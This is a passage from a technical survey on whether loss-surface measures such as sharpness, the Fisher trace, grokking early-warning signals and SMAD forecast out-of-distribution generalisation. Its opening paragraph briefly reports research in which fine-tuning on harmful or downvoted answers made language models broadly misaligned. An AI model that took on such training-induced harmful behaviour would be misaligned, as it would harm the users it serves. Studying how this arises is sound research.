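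A better minimum may still exist even though the search didn't find one. Soligo and colleagues produced a narrow solution with their penalty, and changing the learning rate is a weak way to search for one because it leaves the training objective the same. The results fit the view that ordinary fine-tuning strongly favours the broad solution. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure sharpness or volume, so their results don't show whether the runs reached the same region or several regions with similar behaviour.

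What a low loss implies also depends on the training data. Lower loss went with more misalignment in these experiments because the data taught harmful answers, while in ordinary training a lower loss is usually a good sign. The loss value alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and even the content of the data isn't always a reliable guide. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum, the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some.

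## How early in training can the outcome be forecast?

Researchers usually measure barriers and sharpness on finished models. A forecast made partway through training would be more useful, because a developer could stop a run heading for a bad result or change the rest of its training. Such a forecast is possible only if the outcome is settled well before the run ends and the training loss surface shows what it will be. There is some evidence that models settle on a strategy before training ends, although some switch back and forth. The evidence that the surface shows the strategy early is weaker. Early sharpness does not reliably predict accuracy on shifted data, but it has helped researchers decide when to change the training procedure.

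### When does a run commit to a strategy?

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models to recognise duplicate questions (QQP). At three stages of fine-tuning, they computed the convexity gaps between the models and tracked each model's position relative to the two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. Models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre, so longer training would probably not have moved them to the other cluster.

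Juneja and colleagues infer that a model's final strategy could be detected early in training, but they did not test how accurate such forecasts would be, and they leave early prediction to future work. The three-stage analysis also used the loss on labelled validation examples. Even a perfect forecast of the final cluster would have been of limited use for QQP, because the two clusters did almost equally well on shifted data.

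An early forecast is meant to save computing time, but comparing the models also takes computing time. If a developer pauses the 100 runs a third of the way through and drops 12 of them, the size of the smaller cluster on MNLI, this saves about 40 of the 500 GPU-hours of training, while the comparison takes 114. With 20 models, the comparison would take about 4 GPU-hours and dropping the same share would save about 8, but the smaller cluster would contain only two or three models and might be hard to recognise.

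#### Runs that never settle

Some training runs never settle on one rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fit both rules, so either gives perfect accuracy on familiar data. On the OOD questions, the correct rule scores 100% and the shortcut scores 0%.

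The researchers trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several datasets for 300,000 steps, testing them every 2,000 steps. They measured instability as the average change in OOD accuracy between consecutive tests. For example, accuracies of 90%, 20% and 70% would give changes of 70 and 50 points, an average of 60. Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100% OOD accuracy. The others oscillated, so a correct reading of the model's rule at one checkpoint could be wrong at the next.

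Training loss was steady and nearly the same for all the seeds, regardless of their OOD accuracy. The loss value therefore did not predict OOD accuracy, though the curvature of the loss surface might have.

The training data was more informative. Besides forming questions, the models practised copying statements, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example. When Qin and colleagues left out all such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When all the copied statements were of this kind, the models strongly favoured it. One could have forecast these results before training began, without looking at the loss surface. But when the copied statements mixed the two kinds, for example with 10% lacking the inserted clause, the stable runs split between 0% and 100%. Forecasting a single run would then require information about that run.

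#### How seeds separate the runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits when they trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds. They trained on problems of length up to 35 and tested on problems of length 40. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that largely succeeded and a group that largely failed. The average accuracy across runs therefore describes hardly any of them, and a useful forecast has to predict which group a run will join.

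They saw the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after replacing its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They continued training 80 such versions on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some versions scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored 25% (the rate for guessing) or more. With over 20% MMLU data, all 80 scored about 25% or more. This shows that a change in the data can make an unpredictable outcome predictable, though it isn't an OOD result because MMLU was part of the training mixture.

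Runs that start from the same weights can also generalise differently. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six seeds. The seeds changed the order of the training recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off, but not the initial weights. On held-out recordings from the collection used for training, the share of words the models got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection with different speakers and recording conditions, it varied by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the training collection's held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice.

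No measurement at the starting point could have distinguished these six runs. A forecast is possible only after the order of the data has had some effect, and the study does not show how long that takes. Training for longer did not make the runs more alike. The gap in error rates between ethnic groups varied 1.2 times as much across seeds with three passes through the data as with one.

### Curvature in the first few epochs

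The most studied early measure is the *trace of the Fisher information*, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights. For each training input $x_i$, one draws a label $\hat y$ at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. One then computes the slope of that label's log-probability with respect to all the weights and squares its length. The trace is the average over labels and inputs:

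$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x_i) \big\rVert^2.$$

Take a classifier with a single weight $w$ that gives the label "positive" the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-wx})$. For the input $x = 1$, the slope is $1 - p$ if the drawn label is positive and $-p$ if it is negative. The average square is

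$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 when the model gives both labels equal probability and 0.09 when it gives one label a probability of 90%. In this small model, it equals the curvature of the training loss. In a deep network, the trace approximates the total curvature, and the approximation improves as the predicted probabilities approach the true label frequencies. The calculation doesn't use the correct labels, but it is on the second rung of the ladder because it uses the model's outputs on single training examples.

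In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021) measured the trace of the Fisher information matrix early in the training of image classifiers. To compare runs at the same stage, they measured it once the training loss had fallen to a set level, which took two to seven epochs (passes through the training data). Runs with a high early trace tended to have low final accuracy on ordinary test images. With a small learning rate, the trace rose sharply and the model later overfitted.

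Like sharpness at the end of training, the early trace may reflect little more than the learning rate. Each point in the main comparison combines several seeds trained at one learning rate, and each dataset has only three learning rates. The comparison does not test whether the trace can distinguish two seeds with identical settings, as it would have to for the 100 BERT models.

The study gives better evidence that the early phase matters. Jastrzębski and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss to keep the trace low. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 76.9% accuracy with a well-chosen learning rate and 71.3% with one that was too low. With the penalty, the low learning rate gave 79.7%. The penalty helped much less when they introduced it many epochs later.

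They also trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong regularisation (measures against overfitting) and one with weak. They then continued each network eight times with different seeds, with the same weak regularisation in all 16 runs. The continuations of the network with the lower trace tended to end in flatter minima, so the first 20 epochs had largely determined how flat the final minimum would be.

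The same design could show when OOD behaviour is settled. One would save a checkpoint, continue training from it several times with different data orders, and compare how well the runs do on the shifted data. If their results differed, no measurement at that checkpoint could predict all of them.

### Using curvature to time a change in training

Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the early measures on shifted data. They used *gradual unfreezing*, which at first trains only the top of the network, then makes the next block of layers down trainable every $k$ steps. Their ResNet-18 image classifier has five blocks below the output layer, so with $k = 200$ the whole network is trainable after 1,000 steps.

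They studied three settings:

- They trained image classifiers from random weights and tested them on corrupted images.
- They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on one style of image, such as sketches, and tested it on others.
- They fine-tuned small added parts of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on English tasks and tested it in other languages.

Gradual unfreezing improved OOD accuracy in all three settings when the interval was well chosen. The largest gain was on corrupted handwritten digits, where accuracy rose from 33% to 64% with the best interval. Most other gains were between 1 and 5 points. Too long an interval reduced performance on both familiar and shifted data. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose only from 56.9% to 58.3%.

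#### High sharpness, better results

When training started from random weights, gradual unfreezing raised average-case sharpness, worst-case sharpness and the Fisher trace in the early steps. Yet the resulting models did better on shifted data than those from standard training, the opposite of what one would forecast from Jastrzębski and colleagues' result.

The two findings don't directly conflict, because Jastrzębski and colleagues varied the learning rate and tested on familiar images, while Liu and Gurevych froze layers and tested on shifted ones. Liu and Gurevych also divided the trace by the number of trainable weights, which is small while most layers are frozen, so the division may account for part of the rise in the trace. But the implications of a high early value evidently depend on the training method. When Liu and Gurevych fine-tuned the vision transformer, the measures disagreed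 at first. They conclude that early sharpness and Fisher trace may not indicate how well a model will do out of distribution.

#### Waiting for the measures to settle

They did find a use for the measures. In standard training, all three change rapidly at first and then level off. Liu and Gurevych suspected that the best unfreezing interval lies shortly after this change, and they wrote an algorithm to find it:

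1. Train only the top of the network, and record the chosen measure on training data every ten steps.
2. Find the end of the initial rapid rise.
3. Smooth the later values with a moving average over three or eight readings.
4. Find the first point where the smoothed value changes by no more than 2%, and use that step number as $k$.

Suppose the smoothed readings after the rise, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.86. The successive changes are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, so the algorithm stops at the third change. For ResNet-18 on the handwritten digits, it chose 210 steps with the Fisher trace and 270 with either kind of sharpness.

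Each chosen interval was compared with ten random ones per training dataset. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the chosen interval gave the better OOD result.

| Model and shift | Fisher trace | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images (three datasets) | 83% | 60% | 60% |
| VGG-11, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
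| Vision transformer, new image styles | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, new languages | 80% | 40% | 45% |

The main text gives win rates from 60% to 90%, but the appendix adds results for VGG-11 and for sharpness on languages, where some rates fall below the 50% expected from random choice. Many of these rates are also imprecise. With ten comparisons, the win rate from random choice has a standard error of about 16 points, so a rate of 60% or 40% is no evidence either way. The 83% for ResNet-18 comes from 30 comparisons and is more convincing, though the comparisons within each dataset share a chosen interval and so are not independent.

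A method can beat random intervals and still improve only slightly on standard training. Using the Fisher trace raised accuracy from 33.4% to 54.1% on corrupted digits, but only from 72.4% to 73.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 71.8% to 72.5% on language inference in other languages.

Liu and Gurevych also applied their algorithm to the Fisher penalty. Jastrzębski and colleagues had noticed that a short delay before introducing the penalty can help. On CIFAR-10, a delay of between 1,000 and 3,000 steps gave the best balance between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on corrupted ones. The algorithm chose three delays, one for each measure, ranging from 1,930 to 2,410 steps. All three gave better accuracy on corrupted images than applying the penalty from the start.

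The algorithm needs only training data to choose an interval, which is a modest but practical use of the training surface for OOD performance. Designing it required more than training data, because Liu and Gurevych formed their hypothesis after seeing how different intervals affected accuracy on shifted images. The algorithm also does not predict how accurate the resulting model will be or which shortcuts it will use.

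### Early signs of grokking

Grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, is a natural test for early forecasts because the delay can be long. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a run on modular addition in which a small transformer fitted its training examples within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to get the held-out examples right.

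Notsawo and colleagues proposed looking for oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps. Their measure, *spectral energy*, filters out the slow downward trend and sums the squares of the remaining fluctuations, so a reading 0.1 away from the trend contributes 0.01, while one 0.01 away contributes only 0.0001. The measure uses only the training loss along the path that training took, so it belongs on the first rung.

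Researchers trained models with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. A map of early spectral energy resembled a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. If the resemblance holds for new runs, a developer could stop unpromising runs after 4% of training.

A resemblance between two maps is weaker evidence than a scored forecast with a fixed threshold. The settings also affect both maps. Notsawo and colleagues note that a large learning rate can increase oscillations without causing grokking. As with the Fisher trace, the harder test would be to hold the settings fixed and predict which seeds succeed.

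#### Does the order of two training steps matter?

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a different signal, the *commutator defect*. Take two small batches of training examples, A and B. From the current weights, make one gradient step on A and then one on B, which leads to $\theta_{AB}$. Go back and make the steps in the opposite order, which leads to $\theta_{BA}$. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the lengths of the two steps as measured from the current weights:

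$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the slopes of the loss on the two batches and $\eta$ is the step size. If the slopes were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and $D$ would be zero.

Xu tested the defect on SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on a task where it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. An alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its initial level. The alarm came before the jump in test accuracy in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 of the bracket runs that did. At slow learning rates, it came with 90% to 97% of the training before the jump still to go. On both tasks, the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples.

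For SCAN, Xu fitted the formula

$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t^{1.18},$$

where $t$ is the step at which grokking occurs and $\Delta t$ is the length of the warning. A run that groks at step 1,700 would give about 970 steps' notice. But one has to know when grokking will happen to use the formula, and it can't hold for slow runs. Above about 39,000 steps, it puts the warning before the start of training, while the slowest SCAN run took about 115,000 steps.

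False alarms are a more serious problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which studies the same measure, reports that the defect also grows in runs that never generalise, including runs without weight decay and runs on arithmetic operations that the network never learns to generalise. A growing defect can therefore show that the loss surface around the weights is changing, but not whether grokking will follow.

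The definition of the defect suggests one possible reason. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, and the losses on the two batches are $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. Both have a curvature of 1 everywhere. With a step size of 0.1, swapping the order of the two steps always moves the endpoint by 0.01. At $w = 2$, the steps have lengths 0.2 and 0.1, so the defect is $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. At $w = 1.1$, the lengths are 0.11 and 0.01, and the defect is about 9. The defect is 18 times larger because the slopes are smaller, even though the curvature is the same. Slopes also become small when a network has memorised its training examples, whether or not it will later generalise.

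The absence of a rise in the defect may be more informative than a rise. In Xu's experiments, the defect rose beforehand in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked, so a run whose defect has not risen is probably not about to grok.

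## Which measures rank models correctly when many are compared?

Most of the studies described so far tested a few measures on models that researchers had trained or picked for the purpose. Larger benchmarks compute dozens of measures on the same thousands of networks, so they can compare the measures with each other and with simple alternatives. No measure has ranked models correctly in every test. But on images with added noise, choosing a model by some kinds of sharpness worked far better than choosing at random, and about as well as choosing by accuracy on held-out images like those used in training.

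### How a single study can mislead

Sharpness partly reflects the learning rate, so it may predict errors well in a study that trains networks at several learning rates. A study that fixes the learning rate and varies something else might find no correlation.

To address this problem, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, systematically varied common training settings, or hyperparameters, across more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. They compared more than 40 measures on familiar data. Besides ranking many networks at once, they computed Kendall's $\tau$ within groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter and averaged the results. According to Nakai and colleagues' summary, some sharpness measures and measures derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did well, while many based on the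 size of the weights were less reliable.

An average can still hide failures. In the six invented models that illustrated Simpson's paradox, A, B and C had no augmentation, and D, E and F did. Suppose that each set of three used the same three learning rates. Sharpness orders the models perfectly within both sets, so $\tau$ is 1 in these two groups. It wrongly orders A and D, B and E, and C and F, which differ only in augmentation, so $\tau$ is −1 in these three groups. The average over the five groups is −0.2, which makes sharpness look like a weak measure even though it is always right about the learning rate and always wrong about augmentation.

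Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore looked at the worst case as well as the average. They took pairs of settings that differed in one hyperparameter, such as depth 3 and depth 4, and trained ten networks at each setting. That gives 100 pairs of networks. If $C$ and $C'$ are a measure's values for the two networks in a pair, and $G$ and $G'$ are their generalisation gaps, the *sign error* is the average over all the pairs of

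$$\frac{1 - \operatorname{sgn}(C' - C)\,\operatorname{sgn}(G' - G)}{2}.$$

The function sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Each pair therefore contributes 0 if the measure orders it correctly and 1 if not, so random guessing would average 0.5.

In 1.6 million comparisons on two image datasets, each of 24 measures had a sign error of 1 for at least one pair of settings, meaning that it predicted the wrong direction of change every time. One flatness measure did well when depth changed from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it changed from 4 to 5. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The effect of width was hard to predict, partly because only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings with different widths differed in error by more than the noise.

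This strict standard suits Dziugaite and colleagues' aim of testing theories meant to explain generalisation. But someone choosing a model could accept a measure that sometimes fails, provided they knew which changes in training it works for.

### Forty measures on corrupted images

The 2019 and 2020 benchmarks tested networks on data like their training data. Nakai and colleagues extended the approach to corrupted and perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a simple three-layer convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNetV2-32 and Network in Network (NiN). They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, as well as the depth and width of NiN. This gave 12,975 finished runs.

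They computed 40 measures for these networks, without using any shifted images:

| Family | Number of measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and output | 5 | The training loss itself |
| Norm and margin | 10 | The length of the weight vector |
| Sharpness | 12 | The rise in training loss when the weights move |
| Optimisation | 5 | How much the slope of the loss varies between batches |
| Information criteria | 3 | A penalty for the number of weights |
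| Calibration and confidence | 5 | The difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy |

The optimisation family also includes the *input-gradient norm*, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the pixels change, with the weights held fixed. The prediction target in each test was the train-to-shifted gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on the corrupted or perturbed images.

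The first test scored each measure by its average $\tau$ when one hyperparameter was varied at a time. A sharpness measure scored highest on corrupted images, averaging 0.21 over the three architectures, which means it ranked about 60% of pairs correctly. On perturbed images the highest score was 0.29. The input-gradient norm scored 0.18 on corrupted images but −0.03 on ordinary test images, so testing on ordinary images alone would have given no reason to use it.

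These scores are much lower than those from the simpler method of ranking all the runs together. For a version of adaptive sharpness, the correlation on corrupted images was 0.33 with that method and 0.17 when only one hyperparameter varied at a time.

The second test used the sign error, giving less weight to pairs of networks whose gaps were almost equal. For NiN on corrupted images, many measures had an average sign error close to 0.5 or higher when the learning rate changed. This is a serious weakness because developers routinely tune the learning rate. It did not affect every measure equally, and in the correlation test plain sharpness correctly ordered about two thirds of the NiN pairs with different learning rates. More measures ordered the networks reliably when weight decay changed.

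### Choosing a single model

The third test asks how good a model one would get by trusting the measure. For a set of candidate models, *normalised regret* is

$$\frac{\text{gap of the chosen model} - \text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap} - \text{smallest gap}}.$$

The regret is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst. Suppose three runs have gaps of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.35, and the measure ranks the middle one best. The regret is $(0.26 - 0.20)/(0.35 - 0.20) = 0.4$. Choosing at random among the three would give an average regret of 0.47.

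Nakai and colleagues applied each measure to 26 sets of candidates, 13 for each kind of shift. These are some of the results:

| Rule for choosing | Mean regret | 95% interval | Choice among the best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness × distance from starting weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Lowest input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Lowest plain sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
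| Highest accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |

The first measure is the largest rise in training loss after adding random noise to the weights several times, multiplied by a number proportional to how far training moved the weights from their starting point. Using distance alone to choose the run that had moved least gave a regret of 0.753, the worst of all 40 measures.

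All five rules clearly beat random choice, but their intervals overlap heavily, so the table does not show that sharpness is better than validation accuracy. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat the 26 sets as independent even though sets for the two shifts can contain the same trained networks. Luck probably also raised the score of the measure that came first out of 40. Still, plain sharpness needs no held-out labels, so it would be useful even if it only matched validation accuracy.

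Some sharpness measures performed well here and others poorly. The 12 measures had an average regret of 0.291, and the worst reached 0.659. The results also depend on the architecture. For ResNetV2-32, the sharpness measures averaged 0.338, barely better than the 0.364 for random choice, though this comparison has only six sets.

#### The effect of the loss threshold

The table includes only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. Nakai and colleagues did not fix this threshold in advance.

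Choosing by the gap can favour a less accurate network, but the threshold does limit this problem. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct category a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that image is at least 0.69. If its average loss on the training images is 0.01 or less, it misclassifies at most about 1.4% of them. Its gap is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of its error rate on shifted images.

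Without the threshold, the best sharpness measure has a regret of 0.071 and clean validation accuracy has a regret of 0.300, and their intervals no longer overlap. However, the larger pool can include networks that learned very little, and these can have small gaps. For example, a network with 40% accuracy in training and 38% on corrupted images has a gap of only two points. Its weights may also have moved very little, which would lower its score on that sharpness measure. Choosing by validation accuracy would avoid this network and therefore give a high regret. The thresholded results are therefore the better guide for someone who wants an accurate model.

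#### Finding the right measure for a shift

Nakai and colleagues used ten sets of networks to simulate a developer choosing a measure by testing the candidates on a similar shift. Labelled results from one shift brought no visible advantage on the other, even though both shifts consisted of Gaussian noise. When they chose the measure using labelled results on corrupted images and applied it to perturbed ones, the regret was 0.196, compared with 0.159 when they chose it by its performance on clean test images. In the other direction, the regrets were 0.274 and 0.207. The intervals around these figures are wide.

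The best measures also changed with the strength of the corruption. None of the five best measures at the mildest level was among the five best at the next level. Some of this change is probably due to chance, because there were only four or five sets at each level.

### Why the results on transformers look different

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did not predict performance in the transformers they tested, and that flatter versions of CLIP made more errors on shifted images. Nakai and colleagues tested neither transformers nor natural shifts, so the two sets of results can both be right, though other differences could also explain the disagreement.

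Architecture is probably only part of the explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, and the direction of the correlation depended on which version of adaptive sharpness they used. Varying one hyperparameter at a time doesn't explain the more positive results, since it weakened the correlations in the 2026 benchmark.

Pretraining may matter more. Unlike CLIP, a network trained from random weights has no pretrained features that a high learning rate could damage. A measure that detects the effects of training settings could work on the 2026 collection but be useless for the BERT models, which differed only in their random seeds.

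The kind of shift is another plausible cause. Noise changes individual pixels, so a network whose loss reacts strongly to small pixel changes is likely to perform poorly on noisy images. Recognising a sketch or noticing that two nouns have swapped places requires a different ability from tolerating small pixel changes.

The result also depends on which quantity is being predicted. For ResNetV2-32 with different learning rates, plain sharpness had a $\tau$ of 0.21 with the train-to-corrupted gap, but −0.52 with the drop from clean to corrupted test accuracy. The negative value means that flatter networks tended to lose more accuracy. A larger drop, like a larger gap, does not necessarily mean a worse model. Separating these explanations would require running the same three tests on transformers, with both noise and natural shifts.

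### Measuring the shape of a wider region

Sharpness describes the surface close to the trained weights. *Landscaper*, a February 2026 paper that presents software for analysing loss surfaces, introduces a measure of a wider region. It is called the saddle-minimum average distance, or SMAD. One computes it in four steps:

1. Find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply at the trained weights. These are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the software typically uses between two and five.
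2. Compute the loss on a grid of points along those directions. With 11 steps per direction, two directions need 121 points and five need about 161,000.
3. Find every local minimum on the grid, and the lowest pass that connects it to another basin. Imagine water rising over the surface. A pool forms at each minimum, and two pools merge when the water reaches the pass between them.
4. For each minimum, take the height from the minimum to the pass, divide it by the full range of losses on the grid, and multiply by the share of grid points that belong to that basin. SMAD is the average of these numbers.

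In symbols, for $k$ minima,

$$\text{SMAD} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_i}{R}\cdot\frac{w_i}{N},$$

where $p_i$ is the height to the pass, $R$ the range of losses, $w_i$ the number of points in the basin and $N$ the number of points on the grid. Suppose a grid of 100 points has losses from 1 to 11 and two minima, at 1 and 2, with a pass at 4 between them. If their basins contain 60 and 20 points, SMAD is $(0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2)/2 = 0.11$. Lowering the pass to 2.5 would reduce it to 0.05. A low value therefore indicates shallow or well-connected basins.

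SMAD can move in the opposite direction to sharpness. Between two checkpoints of a BERT model in pretraining, sharpness, measured as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, rose tenfold while SMAD fell by 40%. But SMAD depends on the slice of the surface examined. In one model, basins that looked separate in a slice along three directions were part of a single valley in a slice along five.

#### Six models of a chemical reaction

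The claim about OOD performance is based on neural networks that predict a catalyst's selectivity, meaning which of several possible products a reaction favours. The training data came from published reactions, and the OOD data from a separate set of experiments. The six versions of the model differed in data augmentation or chemical features. The errors below are root-mean-square errors.

| Version | ID test error | OOD error | SMAD (× 10⁻⁴) |
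|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold augmentation | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Charge features | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| xTB features | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| No augmentation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 6.8 |
| 100-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| 20-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 22 |

Across the six models in this table, SMAD and OOD error have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.93, which measures how closely the two rankings of the models agree. The researchers computed the loss surface on the labelled ID test set, which puts this result on the third rung of the ladder. The same labels also give the ordinary ID test error, which has a rank correlation of 0.90 with OOD error. Six models are far too few to distinguish these two correlations.

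*Landscaper* offers a second argument that SMAD adds information. It leaves out one model at a time and predicts that model's OOD error from the other five. The typical mistake is 0.135 using ID error alone and 0.020 with SMAD added. However, 0.135 is larger than the gap between the lowest and highest OOD errors, which are 0.50 and 0.59. Nearly all of it comes from the model without augmentation, for which a straight line through the other five models predicts an OOD error of about 0.89 when the true value is 0.57. Guessing the average of the other five models each time would give a typical mistake of 0.041. SMAD still improves on that, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

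The paper's other experiments gave mixed results. Among three CIFAR-10 networks, the most accurate had the lowest SMAD, but the one with the highest SMAD was more accurate than the one with the middle SMAD (55% against 49%). In a comparison of two architectures on ten molecular properties, differences in SMAD did not correlate significantly with differences in accuracy, while differences in total curvature did.

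## What does other evidence add to the loss surface?

A forecast from the training loss surface alone leaves out evidence that developers usually have. They can examine how a model represents its training examples, and most also keep some labelled validation data. Some have unlabelled examples of the new data. On several benchmarks this evidence ranks models far better than sharpness does, but each kind fails on some distribution shifts.

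### The geometry of a network's representations

Before its last layer, an image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. Pictures of one category form a cloud of points in feature space. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the shape of these clouds predicts how well the features work for categories the network has never seen.

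The researchers trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay and seed. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using labelled images of new categories from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They used the test accuracy of this *linear probe* as their measure of OOD generalisation.

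The simplest of their measures is the *participation ratio*, which counts the directions in which a cloud is spread out. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the cloud's $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$D_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

A cloud with equal variance in four directions has a ratio of 4. One with a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another has a ratio of 100/82, or about 1.2.

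The *effective dimension* $D$ is a similar count that gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the categories. The *effective utility* $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1, and is low if the network has squeezed the clouds without making the categories easier to separate. Both appear in a formula for how easily a linear boundary can separate the categories:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

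Here $P$ is the number of categories and $R$ measures how widely each cloud spreads around its centre. $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly project the features and still separate the categories at least half the time. With $P = 2$, $D = 9$, $\Psi = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 10. Halving $D$ halves $N_{\text{crit}}$ to 5, so flatter clouds make the familiar categories easier to separate.

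In the paper, flatter clouds are a bad sign for new categories, as lower effective dimension and utility go with lower probe accuracy. The text of a poster by Chou and colleagues gives the opposite direction, but the correlations plotted on it agree with the paper. Over 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and OOD dataset, the correlation between effective dimension and probe accuracy was always positive, from 0.62 to 0.95. For CIFAR-10 test accuracy, it ranged from −0.96 to 0.76.

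A plausible reason is that a network can discard features it doesn't need for ten categories, even if they would help with other categories. This reasoning applies only to trained networks with similar ID accuracy, because untrained networks also have a very high effective dimension but generalise badly.

The measures gave similar correlations on the training images, so they need no held-out data. They belong on the second rung of the ladder, where a predictor may use the model's internals. But the networks in each comparison differed in learning rate and weight decay as well as seed, so effective dimension may partly reflect those settings, as sharpness does. The pattern also did not hold on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where Chou and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one.

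#### Choosing between two versions of a pretrained model

Chou and colleagues then applied their finding to 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility would do better in linear probes on nine other datasets, and made no prediction if either difference was too small to measure reliably.

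The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The reported figure for choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy is 37%, but that matches a count over all 20 architectures, while the 126 comparisons come from only 14. On those 14, choosing by ImageNet accuracy is right about 32% of the time.

However, always choosing the older version would have been right nearly as often, in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric rule's advantage of seven comparisons comes entirely from a wide ResNet, the only architecture for which it chose the newer version. The experiment shows that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with less transferable features, but it gives little evidence that geometry can identify the better version case by case. The choice also mattered less when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, because both versions then performed similarly.

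### Ranking checkpoints from source data

Representation geometry can also be used to choose when to stop training. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) ranks a model's saved checkpoints without using any data from the new distribution. For each checkpoint, it takes the features of 100 labelled validation images per category. It then links two images of the same category if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, which turns each category into a network.

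The score combines measures of how the whole network of points is connected, how regular each neighbourhood is, and how many loops and separate pieces there are. The researchers weight these measures so that rotating the features or adding mild noise leaves the score nearly unchanged, while shuffling the labels or features makes it worse. The method belongs on the third rung because it uses labelled validation images.

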